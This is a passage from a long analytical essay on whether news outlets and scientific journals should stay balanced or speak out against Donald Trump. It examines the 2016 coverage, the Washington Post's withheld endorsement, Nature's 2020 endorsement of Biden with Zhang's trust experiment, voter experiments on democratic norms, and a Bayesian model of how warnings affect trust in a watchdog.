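The Boykoffs' article offers less support for abandoning balance in political coverage than political reporters often suppose. It quotes the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who wrote that giving equal weight to the best arguments of both sides is "a fundamental check on biased reporting" when the issue is political or social. He objected only to applying the rule to science.

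Boykoff and Boykoff arguably crossed that line themselves. They also examined how 367 stories treated proposals for action, and found that 78 per cent gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent measures, or to voluntary and mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory cuts. A blog post, Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), accepted that reporters had misrepresented the science but objected that the Boykoffs had confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. A climatologist knows far more than a voter about carbon dioxide, but not about how much a country should pay to emit less of it. An editor makes the same mistake by reporting "Trump is unfit to govern" as a finding like "carbon dioxide warms the planet".

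Coverage also has no effect on the physics of the atmosphere, whereas a politician can cite a hostile headline as proof that the press is against him, as Trump has done throughout his career.

### The 2016 campaign

Jim Rutenberg, then the media columnist of the New York Times, wrote in August 2016 that reporters who thought a Trump presidency dangerous would let this show, and would come closer to opposing a candidate than they ever had. He called that position untenable by normal standards, but thought those standards might not be enough. The next month the newspaper used the word "lie" in a front-page headline about Trump's long-standing claim that Obama was born abroad. Gerard Baker, who edited the Wall Street Journal, said in January 2017 that he would be careful with that word because it implies an intention to deceive. A reporter can use a birth certificate to show that a statement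 is false, but needs further evidence to show that the speaker, whether Trump or anyone else, knew it.

Jay Rosen, a press critic who taught journalism at New York University, argued in a September 2016 essay that campaign reporting assumed two broadly similar parties, and that the asymmetry between them "fries the circuits" of the mainstream press. A reporter trained to find a matching fault on the other side will find one, even if it is much smaller.

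Thomas Patterson of Harvard's Shorenstein Center studied general-election coverage on five television networks and in five newspapers. Trump's coverage was 77 per cent negative and Hillary Clinton's 64 per cent, but coverage of their fitness for office was 87 per cent negative for both. Patterson complained that reporters had made no serious effort to ask whether the accusations against Clinton were as grave as those against Trump. About 42 per cent of the coverage concerned who was winning and 10 per cent policy.

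Duncan Watts and David Rothschild reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that the New York Times ran 150 front-page articles about the 2016 campaign in its last 69 days, and only 16 dealt with policy. The newspaper ran ten front-page articles about Clinton's emails in six days, after the FBI director announced that he was looking at them again. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found about 65,000 sentences on Clinton's emails across many outlets, compared with about 40,000 on all of Trump's scandals combined.

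Whether the email coverage was false balance depends on how serious one thinks the matter was. A Republican who believed that a secretary of state had mishandled secrets and escaped charges because of who she was would not find those numbers excessive, and the FBI's announcement was certainly news. The policy figures are better evidence of failure because one can judge them without ranking the candidates. Someone who read the front page of the Times every day for ten weeks would have learned very little about what either candidate meant to do in office.

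### The case that the press overcorrected

Conservatives say the press's failure began after the election. Patterson found that coverage of Trump's first hundred days as president was 80 per cent negative, and that even Fox News's coverage was slightly more negative than positive. Coverage this negative would be fair if Trump had governed badly enough, so specific errors are better evidence of bias. News organisations gave much attention to a dossier of unproven allegations about Trump and Russia. A former British spy compiled it, and Clinton's campaign had helped pay for his research. In 2021 the Washington Post removed large parts of two articles about the dossier's sources because it no longer stood by that reporting.

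The other common example is the coverage of Joe Biden's age. After the June 2024 debate that ended his campaign, critics said reporters had avoided covering his decline because they feared helping Trump. This is partly unfair, since the Times had written about Biden's age often enough to anger the White House, and the Wall Street Journal had published a long investigation three weeks before the debate. But some commentators had attacked that investigation as a Republican smear, as one might expect from people who judge a story by whom it helps. Journalists who regard one candidate as an emergency have a reason to go easy on his opponent, and they have to resist it to be evenhanded.

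### Rosen's stakes and Sulzberger's independence

Rosen's advice for the 2024 campaign was "not the odds, but the stakes". He wanted reporters to spend less time on who was likely to win and more on what each candidate's victory would mean for American democracy. This rule is evenhanded about topics, since a newspaper can ask every candidate what they would do with the Justice Department, the army and the civil service, and give each answer as much space as it warrants. Some reporters were already doing this. In 2023 Charlie Savage, Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman of the Times began a series on Trump's plans for a second term, including bringing independent agencies under presidential control. They based it largely on what he and his allies had said they would do.

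Rosen also wanted newsrooms to say openly that they were for democracy, but editors resisted this. Joe Kahn, executive editor of the Times, told Ben Smith of Semafor in May 2024 that voters had several concerns, including immigration and the economy, and that the press should not drop these subjects to run coverage that favoured Biden. In his view, a free press served democracy by reporting rigorously on both candidates. His critics answered that he was treating the survival of elections as one issue among many. Kahn's argument is stronger as a warning about audiences than as a way to set priorities, since the issues voters name in polls depend partly on what newspapers have told them.

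A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, defended journalistic independence at length in a September 2024 essay for the rival Washington Post. He described how the leaders of Hungary, India and Brazil had weakened journalism without openly banning it. They encouraged the public to distrust reporters, used taxes and regulation against critical outlets, brought costly lawsuits, urged powerful supporters to use similar tactics, and rewarded owners who cooperated. Sulzberger said that Trump and his allies had praised these methods, and he gave reasons to expect Trump to copy them.

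He then rejected the conclusion many of his readers would have drawn, saying that he had no interest in "wading into politics" and that it would be short-sighted for journalists to give up their independence for fear that someone might later take it away. He named Trump and gave the evidence but declined to oppose him, which makes this a clear example of candor within nonpartisanship.

The newspaper's separate editorial board endorsed Harris less than four weeks later. News reporters have no part in such decisions, but a Trump supporter who saw "The New York Times endorses Harris" had little reason to care about that separation. Sulzberger was also discussing a threat to his own business. That does not make him wrong, but a sceptic could hear him as one more owner defending his company.

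### The Washington Post withholds an endorsement

On 25 October 2024, eleven days before the election, the Washington Post's publisher, William Lewis, announced that the newspaper would not endorse a presidential candidate in that election or any future one. He described this as a return to the newspaper's roots and a way to trust readers to make up their own minds. The Post had endorsed someone in every presidential election since 1976 except one, always a Democrat, and its editorial writers had already drafted an endorsement of Harris.

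The Post's own reporters, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that its owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, had made the decision. Lewis said that Bezos had not read or commented on any draft. Both accounts can be true, since an owner can stop an editorial without reading it. Three days later, Bezos defended the decision in a signed essay. He argued that endorsements do not sway elections but do make people think a newspaper is biased, at a time when Americans trusted the media less than Congress. He denied any bargain with Trump and blamed the timing on "inadequate planning".

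Many people suspected another motive. Amazon sells computing services to the government, and Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, competes for federal contracts. In 2019 Amazon accused Trump of costing it a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion because he disliked Bezos and the Post. Blue Origin's chief executive met Trump on the day of the announcement. Bezos wrote that he had not known about the meeting beforehand and had sighed when he heard of it. No evidence of a bargain has come out. Marty Baron, who had edited the Post during Trump's first term, called the decision cowardice.

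NPR reported that more than 200,000 people had cancelled their digital subscriptions to the Post by the following Monday and 250,000 by Tuesday, about a tenth of its paying readers. Several members of the editorial board stepped down, and at least two columnists resigned. The owner of the Los Angeles Times, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had also blocked an endorsement of Harris, and that paper's editorials editor had resigned two days before the Post's announcement.

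Bezos had a reasonable argument about the effect of endorsements, though he overstated it. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 elections and found that they moved some readers, mostly when the choice was surprising. The Washington Post had endorsed only Democrats for president since 1976, so choosing Harris would have surprised nobody. Bezos also had some support for his argument about trust, because an experiment found that Nature's endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal.

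The timing weakens his case. If the Post had announced in 2023 that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates, the rule would have applied to whoever ran, and few people could have called it a favour. Instead, the owner waited until the paper's writers had chosen Harris, which turned a general rule into a decision about one candidate. Overruling his own editorial board also made it hard for him to look independent, because the decision benefited a man who might soon have power over his other companies.

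The Post lost readers who wanted it to speak out, and there is no sign that Republicans replaced them. This loss was unexpected because people who urge restraint usually fear that candor will drive away the other side. In Gallup's polling, the share of Republicans with a great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 12 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. One newspaper could hardly have shifted a national figure, but there was no early sign that silence would win back trust.

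### The press in Trump's second term

Bezos went further in February 2025, when he told his staff that the Post's opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to others. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned, and NPR reported another 75,000 cancellations within days. An owner may give his opinion pages a point of view, but this decision is hard to reconcile with Bezos's earlier worry about seeming biased.

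In February 2026 the Post laid off about a third of its staff, and Lewis left days later. Baron said the newspaper had real business problems but that its owner's decisions, beginning with the endorsement decision, had made them far worse by driving away hundreds of thousands of loyal readers. The Post had already lost $77 million in 2023, so the endorsement decision explains only part of its decline.

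Much of what Sulzberger warned about has since happened. The White House shut the Associated Press out of small presidential events because the agency kept using the name Gulf of Mexico. Trump sued the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times for billions of dollars. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit over the editing of an interview with Harris. Many lawyers thought the case was weak, but Paramount was waiting for federal approval of a merger at the time. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a Post reporter, Hannah Natanson, and took her devices. The Justice Department said that it was investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents and that she was not the target. The administration has an explanation for each episode, but together they fit the pattern Sulzberger described before the election, and that should count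 in favour of the people who made the forecast.

Sulzberger held to his position in a May 2025 speech at the University of Notre Dame, where he detailed the administration's actions against the press and said that the Times was nobody's opposition and nobody's cheerleader. That October, the paper's editorial board, which does take sides, published twelve signs of democratic erosion and judged the country on each. Readers could at least dispute the signs one at a time, though the board chose them after watching Trump govern for nine months.

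The press agreed most widely over a rule of conduct. In October 2025 the Pentagon told reporters to accept new restrictions or hand in their passes. The restrictions suggested that reporters might lose access for seeking information officials had not approved. Nearly every major news organisation refused, including Fox News and Newsmax, whose audiences mostly support Trump. They could agree that no government should set such terms for reporters without agreeing on whether Trump was a danger to democracy. The Defense Department called the rules common sense and said they protected national security.

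The dispute at CBS was closer to the old argument about balance. Its new owners had appointed Bari Weiss, a commentator who had accused mainstream newsrooms of liberal conformity, as editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December 2025 she held back a *60 Minutes* report about Venezuelan men whom the administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador. She said it was not ready and needed a fuller account of the administration's case, preferably from an official on camera. Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, answered that her team had asked the administration for comment and officials had declined. She wrote to colleagues that if their refusal could stop a story, the government would have a "kill switch" over reporting it disliked. CBS broadcast the report in January 2026 with additional statements from the administration.

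Weiss was right that readers and viewers should hear the government's side. Alfonsi argued that a reporter can state that side from documents and public remarks, and that waiting for an interview lets the subject of a story decide when it runs. A newsroom that holds stories for lack of comment would also have to hold them when a Democratic administration refused to talk.

### Would candor change votes?

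Many people who want the press to be blunter about Trump hope that this will lead voters to reject him. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how many voters abandon a candidate who breaks democratic rules. In 2018 they asked 1,691 Americans to choose repeatedly between two invented state legislative candidates, whose age, job, party and policies varied at random. Some candidates also supported an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or having a governor of their own party ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

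They supposed that a voter's satisfaction with a candidate depends on policy and on democratic conduct:

*u* = −Σ *α*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² − *δM*

Here *x*ₖ is the voter's preferred position on issue *k*, *c*ₖ is the candidate's position, and *α*ₖ is how much the voter cares about that issue. *M* measures how undemocratic the candidate is, and *δ* is how much the voter minds. A voter leaves a candidate she otherwise prefers only when *δM* outweighs his advantage on policy. As the parties move apart, this advantage grows for most voters, so they will put up with more undemocratic behavior even if they value democracy as much as before.

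On average, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. When the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that real ones usually have, the loss was only 3.5 points. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1 per cent of participants chose their own party's candidate when neither had done anything undemocratic, and 54.8 per cent did so when their own candidate had, so roughly one supporter in eight defected. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own side. Most participants had correctly described the same practices as undemocratic when asked one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance does not explain their leniency.

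Threatening the press hurt candidates more than any other undemocratic position. Candidates lost 16.1 points for saying that a governor should prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct without revealing their sources, and 10.6 points for supporting a partisan redistricting plan worth two seats. Participants penalized candidates even more for cheating on their taxes or having extramarital affairs.

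Graham and Svolik also studied a real case in Montana. The night before a special congressional election in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a Guardian reporter who had been asking about health care. The state's three main newspapers had endorsed Gianforte, and all withdrew their endorsements the next morning. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare them with those who voted after the news broke, using each group's 2016 votes as a baseline. Politically moderate precincts turned against Gianforte, but strongly partisan ones stayed loyal, and he won by six points.

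This is close to an ideal test of candor because the newspapers had no record of hostility to Gianforte, the facts were hardly in doubt, and the story led the news. We cannot tell how much of the small effect came from the editorials and how much from the assault itself, but neither changed the result.

The experiment doesn't show that candor is useless. A loss of 3.5 points to the other candidate changes the margin by seven points, and Trump won the national vote in 2024 by about a point and a half. The experiment also used fairly mild offences, and none of the invented candidates had tried to overturn an election. But the participants read about each offence in a neutral sentence that nobody disputed. Trump's supporters hear the accusations from outlets they distrust, along with his denials, and by 2024 they had been hearing them for years. One more front-page story would presumably have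 less effect than the first mention did in the experiment.

Most later candidate experiments have also found that few voters will cross party lines to punish undemocratic behaviour. The University of Rochester describes one follow-up by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Each invented candidate had a party, views on taxes and racial discrimination, and four positions on democratic norms. Supporters of both parties penalised candidates who would defy the courts, but Republicans preferred those who wanted stricter voter identification rules. The researchers had classed such rules as a departure from equal voting rights, while many Republicans regard them as protection against fraud.

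Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* supports the claim that people knowingly put party first. In surveys between 2017 and 2022, more than 80 per cent of Americans called democracy a good system, but fewer than half consistently supported its norms, and their support weakened when a norm worked against their party. Dolan (2025), in *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, complicates that claim by reporting on research suggesting that people disagree about what democracy is, and that this affects whether they notice a violation. If so, a reporter will achieve more by explaining what an official did, which rule it broke and why the rule exists than by calling him a threat to democracy. For example, a reader who wants strong majority rule may see nothing wrong with defying a judge until someone explains what judges are there to prevent.

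### Accuracy whether or not it persuades

Many journalists would say they owe readers an accurate account even if it doesn't change what readers do, just as a doctor does not withhold a diagnosis because the patient will probably go on smoking. Baron took this view in a 2023 essay defending objectivity, which he described as a way of testing evidence with an open mind. He argued that objectivity does not require false balance, and that reporters should say plainly what they found once they have investigated.

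Accurate reporting also has effects that don't show up in election results. Judges, civil servants, state officials and legislators act on what they read, and at the right moment a few of them can have more influence than a million voters. In a January 2021 phone call, Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, to "find" enough votes for him to win the state, and Raffensperger refused. Newspapers published the recording within a day, so members of Congress had it before they voted on the electoral results.

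If coverage rarely changes committed voters' minds, editors have less reason to slant it for political effect. They will probably not win over Trump's supporters by softening a true story, or defeat him by going beyond the evidence.

Accuracy alone, however, can't settle what editors should put on the front page, how often they should return to it or what they should leave out. Even if every article about Clinton's emails was correct, running ten of them in six days would still have implied that nothing else in the campaign mattered as much. Editors can choose more fairly by asking, as Rosen does, what a candidate would do with the powers of the office than by asking which candidate a story will hurt.

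## Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden

Jeff Bezos wrote that endorsements make a newspaper look biased, but he offered little evidence. The best evidence for his claim comes from a study of a scientific journal's endorsement. On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Nature, a British weekly and one of the most cited journals in science, endorsed Joe Biden. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how Americans reacted when they learned of the endorsement. Trump supporters lost a good deal of trust in the journal, and hardly anyone changed their opinion of the candidates.

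### What the editors wrote

Nature's editors called Trump's response to the pandemic "disastrous". They also attacked him for leaving the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal, as Global Times reported, and for "nationalism, isolationism and xenophobia", as quoted in Reason (2023). They wrote that no recent president had "so relentlessly attacked and undermined so many valuable institutions", including science agencies, the media, the courts, the Justice Department and the electoral system. *Scientific journal ‘Nature’ endorses Biden*, in The Hill, quotes them calling Biden "the nation's best hope to begin to repair this damage". GMA Network reported that the editors also wanted him to reverse Trump's measures on immigration and student visas.

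The editors knew what epidemiologists had advised and how visa rules affect laboratories. They had no such expertise on the Iran deal or the courts, but they published all the charges under Nature's respected name.

Scientific American also endorsed Biden that autumn, the first endorsement in its 175 years. The New England Journal of Medicine published its first political editorial of this kind in 208 years, calling the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" and urging readers not to let them keep their jobs. Scientific American noted that the editorial did not endorse Biden. Nature had already backed Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016, so its endorsement was less of a break with tradition. Because a company publishes Nature, the tax rule that stops American charities from endorsing candidates did not apply.

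### Zhang's experiment

Zhang, then at Stanford's business school, surveyed 4,260 American adults between 28 July and 10 August 2021. A panel company had recruited them online, and all had passed an attention check. He first asked whom they would choose if they could vote again. About 55 per cent preferred Biden and 35 per cent Trump. He excluded those who wanted someone else, leaving 3,885 people.

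A random half of the participants read a short message about the endorsement, followed by a screenshot and a link to the editorial. According to the message, the editors had backed Biden because Trump's pandemic response had been "disastrous" and Biden would listen to science and therefore do better. The other half read a message in the same format about Nature's redesigned website and print edition. Both messages mentioned the journal's prestige.

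Before collecting any data, Zhang had registered his two main measures in *Political Endorsements and Trust in Science during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). They were whether people trusted Nature to be informed when it gave advice, and whether they trusted it to be unbiased on contentious issues. He then estimated

*Y* = *α* + *βDT* + *γD*(1 − *T*) + *δT* + *ε*

where *Y* is a participant's answer, *D* is 1 for people who read about the endorsement and 0 for the rest, and *T* is 1 for Trump supporters and 0 for Biden supporters. The effect of the message on Trump supporters is *β*, its effect on Biden supporters is *γ*, and *δ* is the gap between the two camps among people who read only about the redesign. The remaining terms are a constant, *α*, and random variation, *ε*. The table gives *β* and *γ* in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers varied across the sample.

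| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is informed | −0.854 | +0.108 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.633 | +0.045 |
| Participant asked for Nature's article on vaccines | −0.285 | +0.048 |
| US scientists are informed | −0.130 | +0.049 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.161 | +0.016 |
| Biden would have handled COVID-19 better in 2020 | +0.056 | +0.045 |
| Trump would handle COVID-19 better in 2021 | −0.024 | −0.017 |
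| Biden makes better use of science | +0.045 | +0.014 |

All five losses of trust and interest among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters was. None of the effects on opinions of the candidates was distinguishable from zero, even though the questions covered the same subjects as the message.

Even without the message, Trump supporters rated Nature as less informed than Biden supporters did, by 0.39 standard deviations. The message made that gap about three and a half times as wide and doubled the gap in perceived bias.

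For the third row of the table, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, while the Delta variant was spreading and Americans were searching for news of it. Participants could choose Nature, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, 37.1 per cent of those who had read about the redesign asked for Nature's article, compared with 22.9 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement, a fall of 38 per cent. Such a choice is better evidence than a stated opinion, because people sometimes answer survey questions to show support for their side. But a Trump supporter who avoided Nature could still choose the Mayo Clinic, so the result does not show that anyone went without the information.

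Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to Nature, that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, and asked whether they believed it. The endorsement made no significant difference to their answers. Semafor reported that Trump voters also became less likely to look for information on climate change, but Zhang did not measure that.

### What the experiment could not show

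Nature Human Behaviour, a sister journal, published the experiment along with the referees' comments (*Peer Review Information*). One referee called the paper one of the two or three most important articles on science communication of the past five years. The other thought Zhang had claimed too much. An experiment run after the event could show that an endorsement can lower trust, this referee wrote, but not that it did so in 2020 or would do so again. Zhang softened his conclusion. Because participants had seen one message once and answered questions in the same sitting, he also deleted a suggestion that the effects were likely to last.

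Most Trump supporters don't read Nature. Many who heard of the endorsement probably did so through conservative outlets, which covered it widely and are unlikely to have stressed the journal's prestige. The real endorsement may therefore have reached fewer Trump supporters than the experiment implies, but annoyed those it did reach more. The sample also had too many Biden supporters, but this matters less because Zhang estimated the effect on each candidate's supporters separately.

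The finding that nobody changed their mind needs more caution than the finding about trust. Participants had voted almost nine months earlier and had since watched Biden run the pandemic response for half a year, so an old editorial gave them little reason to change how they compared Biden and Trump. Zhang also excluded people who preferred neither candidate, some of whom may have been the easiest for an endorsement to sway. For committed supporters, though, his estimates are precise enough to rule out anything beyond a small effect.

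Zhang's message also left out what the editors had said about courts and elections. He tested how people respond when a scientific journal endorses a candidate for reasons related to a pandemic, a subject scientists know about. People could respond worse to a warning about democracy from the same editors.

*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) re-analysed Zhang's data and confirmed the large loss of trust in Nature, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen. The philosopher Dan Hicks had already called the effect on trust in scientists negligible in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023). He misread Zhang's standard deviations as points on a five-point scale, but an effect of 0.13 to 0.16 is small in either unit.

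### How a warning changes trust in the person who gives it

People who hear a warning learn something about the politician it names and something about whoever gave it. An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose listeners think it 30 per cent likely that a politician, A, is dangerous. A fair watchdog would name A 80 per cent of the time if A is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if not. A biased watchdog would name A 95 per cent of the time either way. If listeners put the probability of bias at *b*, they expect a warning with probability

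*w*₁ = 0.80(1 − *b*) + 0.95*b* if A is dangerous

*w*₀ = 0.10(1 − *b*) + 0.95*b* if A is not

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that A is dangerous once they have heard one:

*P* = 0.3*w*₁ / (0.3*w*₁ + 0.7*w*₀)

Trusting listeners, who think bias 20 per cent likely, have *w*₁ = 0.83 and *w*₀ = 0.27, so their estimate rises from 30 per cent to about 57 per cent. Suspicious listeners, who think bias 80 per cent likely, have *w*₁ = 0.92 and *w*₀ = 0.78. They expect a warning almost regardless of the facts, so their estimate rises only to about 34 per cent. Replacing each *w* with 1 − *w* gives the effect of silence.

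| | Trusting listeners | Suspicious listeners |
|---|---|---|
| A is dangerous, before | 30% | 30% |
| A is dangerous, after a warning | 57% | 34% |
| A is dangerous, after silence | 9% | 13% |
| The watchdog is biased, before | 20% | 80% |
| The watchdog is biased, after a warning | 43% | 92% |
| The watchdog is biased, after silence | 2% | 22% |

A watchdog that stays silent about A keeps its reputation, and even suspicious listeners start to think it is fair. But the silence also makes trusting listeners believe A is much safer than they had thought. If A is dangerous, the watchdog has misled the people who rely on it most.

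The effect on trust also depends on what people already think of A. Suppose two groups both think the watchdog is probably fair, and put the chance that it is biased at 20 per cent. If one group is 95 per cent sure that A is dangerous, a warning raises its estimate of bias only to 24 per cent. If the other group thinks the danger is only 5 per cent likely, the warning raises its estimate of bias to 64 per cent and its estimate of the danger to only 14 per cent. The second group's response roughly matches Zhang's results, where Trump supporters revised their view of Nature much more than their view of Trump.

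To check whether participants were drawing inferences of this kind, Zhang asked them, before showing any message, how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed someone. People who already expect an endorsement learn little from hearing of one, so their trust should fall less, and it did. Among Trump supporters who thought an endorsement not at all likely, the effect was two to three times as large as among those who were sure it had happened. But the estimates suggest that those who were sure also lost some trust, even though the message should have taught them nothing. Part of the effect may have been irritation at being reminded of the endorsement.

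Hicks offers a different explanation, that people judge scientists by whether they are pursuing a proper aim of science. In his account, Biden voters saw the editors trying to protect public health, while many Trump voters saw scientists shifting blame for the pandemic and seeking more power. If Hicks is right, scientists could lose less trust by explaining why it is their place to speak on the subject. His account is compatible with the Bayesian one, because someone who suspects scientists of seeking power in effect thinks they are probably biased.

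Readers learn something from silence only if they expected a fair watchdog to speak. If everyone knows that a journal never comments on candidates, its silence leaves their estimate at 30 per cent. An editor can therefore avoid both problems by adopting such a rule well before a campaign, which Bezos did not do. Nature's editors no longer had that option in 2020 because they had backed a candidate in 2016. Readers might have taken silence about Trump as a sign that the editors now thought him less dangerous.

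### Nature's defence and its critics

Nature addressed the result openly, publishing a commentary by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, *Political endorsements can affect scientific credibility* (2023), and an editorial, *Should Nature endorse political candidates? Yes — when the occasion demands it*. The editors accepted that endorsing has drawbacks but said that inaction does too. In the wording UnHerd quotes, they thought it right to speak up about candidates who had a record of causing harm, were openly dismissive of facts and threatened the autonomy of scholars. They conceded that endorsements "might not always win hearts and minds", but held that science must speak out when candidates threaten "a retreat from reason".

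Nature's editors said that "silence was not an option" after Trump's four years in office. The Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, replied that silence was an option, and the best one if an endorsement has no effect on the election and damages the journal. The psychologist Stewart-Williams reached much the same conclusion, adding that individual scientists remain free to take any political position they like.

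The critics have the stronger argument about consequences. If inaction is harmful because a bad president may win, an endorsement helps only if it makes that less likely, and nothing in Zhang's results suggests that it does. The endorsement also harms people besides the editors, including readers who turn away from useful health information and perhaps scientists who had no say in the decision.

The editors can still argue, as Marty Baron does of reporters, that they owed their readers an honest judgement whether or not it changed any votes. That is a good reason to publish the charges against Trump but a weaker reason to tell people how to vote, since the editors could have printed every criticism in the 2020 editorial without endorsing Biden. Both the editors and the Washington Policy Center wrote as though the only alternative to endorsing was saying nothing.

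Nature's conditions resemble a conduct standard, and the editors had at least published them before the 2024 campaign. But the conditions are so loose that almost anyone could find that an opponent meets them. They also fit poorly with the journal's endorsement of Obama in 2008, since few scientists regarded his opponent, John McCain, as an enemy of reason. Because the journal chose the Democrat in 2008, 2016 and 2020, a Republican has some grounds to doubt that an emergency was the reason. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* reports that Nature endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

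### Later experiments

Other studies support Zhang's main result. A survey experiment that its researchers described in The Conversation had already found that the journals' 2020 interventions lowered trust in science. A larger follow-up, *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026), reports three preregistered experiments with 6,281 participants, and its full title adds "especially for moderate and conservative Americans". The loss among moderates matters because an editor might dismiss a loss among committed Trump supporters as one that no wording could have prevented. Stewart-Williams also cites research by Cory Clark and colleagues in which people trusted institutions less for taking political positions, even positions they shared. Zhang, however, found no such loss among Biden supporters.

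Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) analysed the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists, then asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different politics. Respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible. The stronger a scientist's political posts were, the less respondents trusted the scientist and the research, particularly if they disagreed with the politics.

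The results for activism are more mixed. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed 491 Americans one climate scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The difference was around 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for trust in Nature's knowledge in Zhang's experiment. In a second study, with 636 people, a scientist's civil disobedience also lowered trust in the scientist's field.

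Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no such harm. They gave 2,856 Americans accounts of a protest against oil and gas drilling, some of which mentioned a scientist who endorsed the protest or joined it. People found the scientist who joined no less credible than the one who only endorsed it. Endorsing and joining both had little effect on people's views on drilling or climate policy. However, as Thürmer and colleagues point out, none of the accounts featured a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so the experiment cannot show whether endorsing it reduced the scientist's credibility.

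Arguing for a policy seems to be safer still. One of Zhang's referees pressed him to discuss a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which a climate scientist's policy advocacy had little or no effect on trust in the scientist or the field. Thürmer and colleagues describe another experiment, in which scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns, but not when the articles called for regulation.

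Hicks and Emilio Lobato tested an even milder statement in 2022, on nearly 1,000 Americans. An invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, presented a conclusion about whether a chemical in plastics was harmful. For some participants, Spence also said that either public health or economic growth should be a national priority. Stating a priority lowered trust by at most 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and possibly not at all. Participants trusted Spence more when the stated priority was public health, even if they put growth first. Hicks takes this as evidence for his view that people consider whether a scientist's aim suits the subject, though he acknowledges that he has a stake in his own experiment.

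These results suggest that scientists lose more trust as they move from policy towards party politics. Zhang draws the same lesson from a scale of advocacy devised by the climate scientist Simon Donner, which places telling people how to vote near the top. The comparison between experiments is rough because they used different subjects and asked different questions. Alabrese and colleagues provide the best support for the conclusion because they varied the strength of political statements within a single study.

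In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, most respondents in most countries agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. Thürmer and colleagues cite an American survey in which 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Neither survey asked about endorsing candidates.

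### Reporting a finding about a candidate

A journal can publish a finding about a politician without endorsing anyone. Its editors might report how many deaths a president's delay caused, with the method and margin of error, or document that he ordered an agency to change its data. The finding may damage him, but readers can check it and decide for themselves how to vote. The New England Journal's editorial falls between such a finding and an endorsement, because the editors told readers to remove the country's leaders without saying whom to elect.

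Zhang's experiment did not directly test the effect of such findings. Everyone in his treatment group read the criticism and the endorsement together, so he could not tell which of them reduced readers' trust in Nature. He left the effect of criticism without an endorsement to future research, and none of the later studies clearly establishes it. The experiments on policy advocacy did not involve a candidate. Graham and Svolik's sentences about invented candidates were not attributed to anyone, so they could not show whether readers would distrust the author of such statements.

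Zhang is fairly hopeful. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, his summary for other researchers, he wrote that scientists need not stand aside whenever an issue becomes polarised, but that endorsing a candidate "may be one step too far". The invented example gives less reason for hope, because listeners who think A is harmless still conclude that the watchdog is probably biased, even though it endorses nobody. Evidence they can check might change their minds if it convinces them that a biased watchdog could not have produced the same warning.

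Researchers could test this with four groups, using the same journal and the same real politician throughout. The first group would read something irrelevant, the second a documented finding about the politician, the third that finding and the editors' criticism, and the fourth the finding, the criticism and an endorsement of his opponent. A second set of messages would cover a politician of the other party. Zhang's experiment had no second set, so it cannot show whether Biden supporters would have been any more forgiving if Nature had endorsed Trump.

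## Expert ratings of American democracy

Nature's editors singled out one candidate in one country. Organisations that rate democracies can avoid singling anyone out by asking the same questions about every government every year and publishing the results whatever they are. If criticised for giving the United States a low score, they can reply that they asked the same questions about Hungary, India and Sweden. One of the largest of these projects is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. In March 2026 it reported that the United States had lost almost a quarter of its democracy score in one year.

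Asking the same questions about every government does not guarantee evenhanded ratings, because the answers depend on the rater's judgment. A rater who dislikes a president can mark his government down on every question and sincerely believe she has been fair.

### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

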